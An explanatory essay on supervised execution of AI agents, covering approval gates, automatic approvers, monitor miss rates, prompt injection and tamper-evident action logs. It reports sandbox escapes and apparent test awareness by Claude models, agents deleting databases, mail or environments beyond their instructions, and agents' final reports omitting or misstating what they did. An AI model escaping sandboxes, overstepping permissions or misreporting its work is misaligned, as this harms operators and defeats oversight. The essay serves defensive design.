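# Supervised execution of autonomous AI agents: action logs, removal of override powers and limits on damage

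## How an AI agent acts and where it can be restrained

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result. Besides producing text, as a chatbot does, an agent can edit files, query databases, send messages and start other programs, often for hours with nobody watching. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Some companies already give agents far more access than this. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

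Supervised execution is meant to make such access tolerable by letting a person or an independent check monitor an agent's actions and stop them before, or soon after, they take effect.

### A release-repair agent

A company that runs an online service might give an agent the job of repairing failed software releases. A release is a new version of the company's program, and it fails if, for example, it crashes on starting. The agent would have to find the cause and then either correct the code or return the service to the previous version (a rollback). Five of the company's systems could help with this.

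| System | Use in a repair | Harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository (the program's source and its history) | Find and correct the faulty change | Harmful code in later releases |
| Deployment system (puts a version into service) | Roll back, or release the correction | An outage, or untested code in front of customers |
| Production database (live customer records) | Check whether the release damaged any data | Deleted, altered or disclosed records |
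| Backups | Confirm that a recent copy exists | Loss of the means of recovery |
| Staff chat | Read reports of the failure, tell engineers about the repair | Leaked conversations, misled staff |

The job needs much less than all five, although handing them all over on the first day would be the quickest way for the company to get the agent working. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar agent whose ordinary account can read the deployment settings, compare the running version with the expected one and inspect the logs, but cannot change anything. To roll back, the agent submits a request that names the service, the target version and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy check then authorises that single operation, and the permission expires afterwards.

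### One turn of the loop

Suppose an engineer sends an agent a message asking it to find out why the afternoon release failed and fix the problem. The message goes first to the runtime, the software around the model that carries out its actions, holds its settings and can refuse a request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime combines standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the engineer's message into a long text called the prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something.

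In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's introductory file. The model's first tool call names the command-line tool and supplies a command that prints the file. At this point the call is only text, so it has not yet affected the computer.

The runtime now checks the request. It can allow the call, refuse it, or hold it at an approval gate until someone authorised decides. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this check because the model's choice of a tool is a proposal with no authority of its own. Something outside the model has to establish who is asking, decide whether the action is permissible, enforce the decision and record it.

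If the call passes, the runtime sends it to the target system with a credential, which is a key, token or password that makes the system accept a request. With a fixed secret key, possession is enough, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Even a valid token with a stated permission limits an agent only coarsely. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission to send e-mail does not specify to whom, or for which task. Similarly, a deployment system that accepts the release-repair agent's token has checked that the token is valid, but not whether this rollback is sensible.

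The system acts and returns a result. The runtime appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message for the engineer. One turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

An action can therefore be stopped at the runtime or at the receiving system. Either can serve as an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can block it. The requirement to cover every action is hard to meet. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

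### Prompt injection

Whatever a tool returns joins the same stream of text as the engineer's instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow their instructions instead. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview, and the model may do so.

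The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat whatever arrives in the form strictly as data. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and developers try to add the distinction between instructions and data afterwards, through training or markers. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate the database attack.

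The release-repair agent is exposed to planted instructions because the logs it reads contain text that outsiders supply. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* describes how attackers used planted text to make a company's log-reading agent stop recording their activity. Attackers can also plant instructions in the tools an agent uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a survey of 542,207 open-source components by Ox Security, a security vendor. Among the suspicious "skills" it found (packages of instructions that agents load), 26 percent contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, and none ran harmful code on installation, since the attackers did not need such code when the agents already had the permissions.

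Security engineers have an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to act for them.

### Delegation to sub-agents

An agent that receives a large task often starts sub-agents for parts of the work. One might read the logs while another searches the code history. Surapani and colleagues describe the resulting chain of authority, which runs from the human user through the operator (the organisation that configures the agent) to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. Authority should narrow at every step, so that a sub-agent that summarises logs, for example, does not have permission to deploy code.

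In practice, information tends to get lost along the chain while the power to act remains. In one such failure, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. Every identity check succeeds, and the payment service has no way to detect that a stranger's e-mail prompted the request.

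Delegation can also protect the main agent. Anthropic observes that a sub-agent can read untrusted material and return only structured facts, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. Delegation becomes a weakness if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would have trusted the material itself.

### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose actions no longer serve its operator, whether through attack, fault or the model's own misconduct.

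Attacks include prompt injection, stolen credentials and misuse by insiders. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an employee who asks a patching agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the employee had no right to ask.

Faults are errors without an adversary, such as a misread instruction or a wrong setting. Jarmak cites a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company could not recover its backups because the same credential gave access to both the live data and the copies. The report does not establish why the agent deleted the database, but the credential's scope was clearly a fault. The release-repair agent would have the same fault if one key opened both the database and the backups.

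Misconduct means the model takes a harmful action nobody requested, such as working around a restriction to finish its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models do this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. These rates were measured under strong temptation, so they are a poor guide to how often models do this in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop.

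Fault and misconduct are not always easy to tell apart. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Either the instruction or the model could be blamed. The cause matters for prevention, because clearer instructions do not stop an attacker. The damage depends much less on the cause than on what the agent's credentials let it access.

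### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. In the simplest form, expected loss is *p* × *D*, where *p* is the probability of a failure over some period and *D* is the damage it causes. If better training cuts *p* to a tenth but the company gives the agent access to systems worth a hundred times as much, the expected loss rises tenfold. Anthropic says that in its own experience, the likelihood of failure has fallen steadily, while the possible damage has grown as models gain capability and access.

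Prompt injection attacks have become less likely to succeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on one benchmark from July 2026, where attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of single attempts and in 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 20.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios.

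These low success rates are less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives about 3 percent for *p* = 0.002 and *n* = 15. The measured rate of 2.0 percent is somewhat lower, presumably because some scenarios resist every attempt, but it is still ten times the single-attempt rate. An agent that reads logs all day gives outsiders a great many attempts for very little effort. More training does not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may simply contain the same attack many times.

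### Restraints inside and outside the model

Training and written instructions act inside the model and change what it tends to do. As Jarmak remarks, a warning in the prompt does not reduce what the agent can do. File permissions, network limits and the choice of credentials act outside the model and limit what the agent can do, whatever its tendencies. For example, an agent cannot leak a credential that never enters the environment where it runs, whether the attempt comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

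Surapani and colleagues argue that neither a prompt nor safety training can serve as an enforcement point, because the model complies only with some probability and nobody can verify its compliance on every possible input. The model also leaves no record of a decision that an auditor could examine. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and a model can satisfy the stand-in while defeating their purpose.

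In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to steal login keys. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from a legitimate user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

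Restraints outside the model also have a weakness, because they operate with little information about an action's purpose. A sandbox can block a command that erases a disk, but it cannot determine whether a particular e-mail serves the user's task. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which placing a check closer to the resource gives it more power to enforce but less context about the task. The company's database can block all deletions by the release-repair agent, but the deployment system cannot assess whether a permitted rollback is wise. A person at an approval gate could judge that, although Anthropic's users approved roughly 93 percent of the requests put to them.

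A monitor, a program that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them, falls between internal and external restraints. It runs outside the agent, but it is often a language model too and misses some of the actions it should catch. Anthropic's monitor catches about 83 percent of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task. Restraints inside the model are useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals that reach the checks, but the limit on damage has to come from outside the model.

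### Three controls

For the release-repair agent, supervised execution comes down to three controls, each of which answers a different question.

Full logging means that software outside the agent records each action the agent requests, the decision on that request and the result, in a form that lets other people review what the agent did.

The rule of no agent override concerns who can change the limits on an agent. Under this rule, the agent cannot set aside or weaken a restriction placed on it, or grant itself an exception.

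Segmentation divides systems, credentials and duties so that access to one part gives no access to the others. This limits how much of the company an agent can reach if it is compromised despite the other safeguards.

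## When a person must approve an agent's action

Supervising an agent requires seeing its actions and being able to stop them in time. A company that records everything its agent does but cannot intervene until the following week is not supervising it, and a stop button is of little use to an engineer who cannot tell what the agent is doing. The check must also be independent of the agent, because a compromised agent would approve its own harmful requests.

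An incident from February 2026 shows why software outside the model must be able to stop an agent's actions. Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research according to Fortune (2026), told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. In a post quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog, Yue explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's history, and her instruction was lost in the process. The agent started deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. An approval gate in the runtime would have held each deletion for her approval, even after the instruction was lost.

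### Four forms of supervision

When each action needs approval, the runtime holds every consequential step until someone accepts or refuses it. The release-repair agent would ask for approval before restarting a server and again before rolling back. The reviewer always judges one concrete action, but may be interrupted dozens of times in an afternoon.

Approving a plan replaces these interruptions with a single decision. The agent proposes a plan, a person accepts or amends it, and the agent carries it out. Devin, a coding agent, stops once for its plan and again when it submits the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But the agent writes its plan before it has investigated much. A plan to find the faulty change and undo it could be carried out with many different commands, some of them harmful, so the runtime still needs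 a way to stop actions that go beyond the plan.

When an agent can act freely within set limits, the company decides in advance which actions it may take, and the agent stops for approval only before taking any other action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical triggers for stopping, including sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. Low confidence is a poor trigger if the model reports it, since a hijacked agent may still report high confidence.

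With review afterwards, the agent acts and a person then examines the result. The reviewer can repair damage but not prevent it, so this approach suits actions that are easy to reverse, provided the review happens soon enough.

One agent can work under all four. Several schemes for recording the choice borrow from the levels of driving automation. At level 0 a person does all the work, and at level 1 the AI only advises. At level 2 the AI acts after a person approves, at level 3 it acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions, and at level 4 it acts alone and a person audits the results later. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most because, from level 3 on, some actions take effect without anyone's approval. A company can set the level separately for each kind of action, such as reading, changing, sending, spending or deleting. The release-repair agent might read logs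 at level 4 but change the live service only at level 2.

### Review and autonomous modes in two products

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in services on Microsoft's cloud, much as the release-repair agent would. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent might report that an application is short of memory, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and wait for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the application and reports afterwards.

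New agents start in Review mode, but incident response plans default to Autonomous, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Review mode covers only operations on the cloud infrastructure. E-mails, chat messages and queries to outside data sources need no approval unless the company adds separate rules. A release-repair agent in this mode would need approval to roll back a release, but could send a wrong explanation to the whole staff without it.

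In earlier documentation, Microsoft described the agent-wide setting as an upper limit on autonomy, so an agent set to Review could not run autonomous tasks. The setting now applies mainly to tasks that have no mode of their own, so an administrator who wants to require approval for every task has to check each one's mode.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, runs by default in what Kiro's *Autopilot* calls Autopilot mode. The agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step, and the user can inspect the changes, revert them or interrupt the agent. In Supervised mode, it pauses after each turn that contains file edits and presents them in small pieces, which the user can accept, reject or discuss one by one. Reverting restores files on the user's own machine but cannot undo a command that has already altered a database somewhere else.

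### Why a mode is not a permission

Microsoft's agent is limited by both its mode, which determines whether it must ask before making a change, and its permissions, which determine whether it can reach the resource at all. In Autonomous mode, it must still request temporary access from a user if it lacks permission for a change. In Review mode, if it already has permission, it needs only a click on "Approve" to change the production system, and anyone who switches it to Autonomous mode removes that requirement.

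Kiro applies permission rules on top of the selected mode, so a rule against an action also holds in Autopilot. Where no rule exists, the agent can read project files and run read-only version-control commands, but it needs a person's approval for everything else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also needs approval in its Manual mode for any command that matches no rule. Requiring approval by default is safer because nobody can list every dangerous command in advance.

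Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes an outage whose cause is disputed. Four people familiar with the matter said that in December 2025 engineers gave Amazon's AI tool Kiro a task and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon attributes the disruption to a misconfigured role and says it affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions. It also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. On either account, Kiro's approval feature did not make up for permissions that were too wide. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

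### When no reviewer answers

An approval process needs a rule for what happens when no one responds. If the action goes ahead after a set time, the process only delays it, and a compromised agent can avoid review by sending its request at night. If the agent waits indefinitely, a service that needs the action may stay down until morning. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

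Refusal is usually the safe default, but it can prolong an outage if a bad release takes the company's service offline overnight and no one is awake to approve a rollback. The company can prepare for this by authorising one specific fallback in advance, such as a return to the last version that ran without faults. The agent can then use that fallback without gaining wider discretion.

Agents running with nobody present need a stricter rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that escalates to a person after blocking an agent three times in a row or twenty times in one session. If there is nobody to ask, the software ends the run.

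### The argument for approval

The case for approval gates rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the action that the agent is really requesting.
2. The reviewer understands what the action will do.
3. The reviewer has the time and attention to judge it.
4. The action that runs is the one the reviewer approved.

If all four hold, an action that a competent reviewer would reject does not run. This also depends on the action reaching the gate, but e-mails in Microsoft's Review mode do not reach it.

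### What the reviewer sees

Approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script.

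A second problem is that a compromised agent that writes its own description can present a harmful action as harmless. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested a remedy in which separate software generates the description from the actual request. The 15 language models used as approvers caught 30 percent of attacks with the agent's description and 98 percent with the generated one. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study included no human approvers, but a person who reads only the agent's account lacks the same information. AWS advises including the agent's reasoning in every approval request, which seems wise only if the reviewer can distinguish that reasoning from the verified facts.

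### What the reviewer understands

An accurate description of an action can still mislead the person approving it if the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The tool is permitted and the recipient is correct, but the agent has put the raw invoice data in the report, and the request doesn't show this.

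In a test of how much the display matters, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
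| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Stating the consequence did not help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. The volunteers judged invented scenarios, so engineers who know their own systems may do better.

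A clearer display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, in which people checked an agent's work. The paper's redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

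To understand an action, a person must also recognise when nobody asked for it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven. A second group decided only on the actions that a language model referred to them, and blocked 54 percent. The model had referred all seven, so a person had approved every one that went through in this group.

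A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They may have wanted some of the actions they approved. Of the people who decided on every action, 88 percent let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might well be welcome. *Are You Sure?* (2026) offers the related explanation that people who delegate work stop asking whether an action is safe and start asking whether the work is done.

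### Time and attention

Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took almost 40 seconds per decision when they had the full history to read. At that pace, a hundred requests would take more than an hour. Participants in Yan's study had less to read and took about eight seconds per decision.

A high approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one in a thousand were harmful. The best-known example is the 93 percent approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

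A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic alternative. Engineers guarding their own production system would presumably refuse more often. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval becoming a habit.

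Attention may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

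Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than developers who knew of none, so a warning campaign is unlikely to solve the problem.

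People may approve an agent's action every time because it is safe, or only because they have stopped reading the prompts. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. This undermines a common way of loosening supervision, in which companies, on Microsoft's advice, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then stop requiring approval for the actions they always approved. Someone should re-examine a sample of those actions before drawing a conclusion from the approvals.

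Approval works better when agents ask for it less often. Permission prompts fell by 84 percent when Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox with no network access by default. Users also seem to think more about larger decisions, since they reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. This difference is a reason to ask for approval of plans, although many users probably reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have noticed a danger.

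### From approval to execution

An agent runtime can run a different action from the one a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in four of the eight runtimes where they could measure it. European payment rules address the same problem by tying the payer's approval to a particular amount and payee, so that changing either cancels the approval. A runtime can tie approval to a particular action if it stores the exact request, executes only that request and accepts each approval once. The release-repair agent's approvals would also need a time limit, because a rollback that was sensible when approved may be harmful after an engineer has fixed the fault by hand.

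### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic approver. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without a check. A language model checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the approver, and instructions planted in a file do not reach the approver directly.

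The model first makes a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. A slower check reasons through the case only if the quick one blocks the action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4 percent. The model caught about 83 percent of actions that overstepped the task, but that figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

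In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant better than any approver does, so doubtful cases of this kind are worth a human's time.

The automatic approver blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Hossain and colleagues also tried an automatic gate, which tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions when the evidence was incomplete. For one agent, the gate cut the share of attempts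 that ended in harm from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

An attacker who finds a request that one copy of an automatic approver accepts can use it against every customer. A group of human reviewers is less vulnerable to this. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack its automatic approver, and the improvements that followed cut the approver's miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

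### The objection that approval becomes a ritual

If people approve nearly everything, requiring their approval may do little except provide someone to blame. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. Users then become "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", who bear the responsibility for failures that others helped cause. The evidence largely supports this objection for routine permission prompts.

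The usual response is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or far-reaching. AWS sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the major agent platforms making a similar shift towards reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent while it works.

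The reply is sound, but asking for approval only rarely is not enough. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could set in, five out of six Anthropic testers approved the dangerous command. The few remaining requests should therefore go to someone who knows the system, has the authority to refuse and can see the consequences.

People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. However, they missed actions when the screen changed too quickly. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt more, which suggests that they supervise in a similar way. This kind of supervision requires somebody to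 be watching, so it doesn't work when an agent runs unattended overnight.

### Sorting the release-repair agent's actions

For each action, the company has to ask whether it can undo the effects, how many people the action would affect, and whether the action is necessary for the repair.

| Action | Supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, settings and logs | Runs freely | Changes nothing |
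| Edit a separate copy of the code | Runs freely, with review before release | Easy to discard |
| Post in the engineers' incident channel | Runs, and notifies the engineer on duty | Cannot be unread, but the audience is small |
| Read individual customer records | Approval | Disclosure is irreversible |
| Roll back to the previous version | Approval, with one fallback authorised in advance | Affects every customer, but delay is costly |
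| Release corrected code | Approval by an engineer who has read the change | Puts new code in front of every customer |
| Delete live data or backups | No permission | Irreversible, and unnecessary for the repair |

If a failed release changed the format of the database, the previous version may be unable to read the new records, and rolling back could make the outage worse. Advance authorisation for a rollback should therefore cover only releases that did not change the database format.

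A company can move an action to a lighter tier by making it reversible. If the agent later took on data clean-up, it could mark records for deletion and leave a separate program to remove them a week later. Approval would be the wrong control for deleting backups, because the agent never needs to delete them and asking for approval would only create the chance that a tired engineer says yes.

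## What a full action log contains and how it is protected

An action log is full if every action passes through a recorder that the agent does not run, and the recorder keeps successful actions, refused requests, the actions of sub-agents and changes to the agent's settings. Refused requests matter even though they change nothing in the company's systems. For example, if the runtime refuses the release-repair agent's request to delete a backup, that request may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

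Leaving any of these out can mislead an investigator. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an e-mail. If the log contains only those two actions, nobody can tell that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the e-mail, that the agent rewrote it and that a person approved the second attempt. Settings matter too, because a rollback without approval is routine if the rules have long allowed it but suspicious if someone relaxed the rules a minute earlier.

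Many agent frameworks do not keep a full action log. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examines ZeroClaw, an open-source framework with a central component for reporting events. Code in 68 of the framework's 200 files bypassed that component and wrote log messages directly, and ZeroClaw had no structured record of the agent's actions.

SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, loses entries in another way. It accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the runtime rejects the reply, asks for a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the runtime had dropped replies for this or one similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the runtime.

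In all 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the runtime wrote the record. This is better than letting the model write it, but an agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to change the runtime's files. A safer recorder runs as a separate process, preferably on another machine, at a point that every action must pass through. The recorder's settings need the same protection from the agent as any other restriction.

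### Action logs, transcripts, network logs and stated reasoning

Engineers may call any of these "the logs", but they support different conclusions.

| Record | Writer | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | A recorder outside the agent | Each request, the decision on it and the result | Why the model chose the action |
| Transcript | Usually the runtime | What the model read and wrote, in order | Anything the runtime left out |
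| Network log | A gateway or proxy | Which systems communicated, when and how much | Changes to local files, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Stated reasoning | The model | The reason the model gave | Whether that reason produced the action |

The transcript is the best place to look for a prompt injection, because it contains the planted text that the agent read. But if the agent ran a setup script, the transcript may contain only the command and whatever the script printed. A network log could then show a connection that the script opened.

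In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave the model's reasoning out of their log because the reasoning's form varies between models, it may contain private material, and a model's supplier may forbid customers to store it. An investigator can still use stated reasoning as a lead if the company stores it separately and labels it as the agent's own account.

Many users read none of these records and rely on the message an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. Recorded reasoning could add little, since only 670 sessions had any and it was typically 40 characters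 long.

Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so these low figures are not evidence of deception. But the messages were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction, and the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. A reader would therefore have the least reliable account when accuracy matters most.

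### One complete record

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, the operation, its target and arguments, the permitted scope, the time, and the origin of the material that led to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record what actually ran, what changed as a result and which version of the software was running. For a rollback by the release-repair agent, the record might look like this:

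| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action number and time | 4182, requested 3 November 2026, 15:41:07 UTC |
| Task and person | Repair task 2207, started by engineer 14 |
| Agent | Release-repair agent 3.2, with the exact model version and settings version 41 |
| Delegation | Main agent, no sub-agent involved |
| Requested action | Roll back the checkout service from version 8.14 to 8.13 |
| Material read beforehand | Crash log (action 4175) and release settings (action 4179), each with a hash of its content |
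| Rule and decision | Rule set 12: rollback needs approval; request held |
| Approval | Engineer 14 at 15:42:50, for this service and version only, valid for ten minutes |
| Credential | Single-use permission 5531 (its number, never the secret itself) |
| Action executed | Roll back the checkout service from version 8.14 to 8.13, sent at 15:42:52 |
| Result | Success at 15:44:31; version 8.13 running on all 40 servers |
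| Chain | Hash of the preceding entry and hash of this one |

The requested and executed actions have separate fields because a runtime can execute something other than what a person approved. Both fields need the full arguments. If an entry contains only "database query", an investigator can tell that a query took place but not which customers' records the agent read. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the seven minimum fields in a draft internet standard for agent authorisation include the requested action but not details such as an e-mail's recipient. A company that logged only those fields could not check whether an agent had followed a rule about recipients, however many events it logged.

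The strength of an approval entry as evidence also depends on which system supplies it. Zhao distinguishes a click recorded in the agent's own chat window from a permission that a separate authorisation server issued for a particular recipient and file. The click is weak evidence because the software under investigation recorded it. Even the server's entry shows only that someone approved from a certain account, not what that person understood.

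Compliance guidance summarised in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) recommends writing each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it after the task. The table therefore combines two entries that share an action number. The recorder writes the request and the decision before the action runs, and adds the result afterwards. If it waited for the result before writing anything, an action that crashed the recorder would leave no record.

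The company must also decide whether the agent may continue when the recorder is unavailable. Continuing leaves the log incomplete, but stopping can delay a repair during an outage. For the release-repair agent, stopping is the better default because engineers can still roll back by hand.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A record is tamper-evident if people can detect a later change or deletion. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

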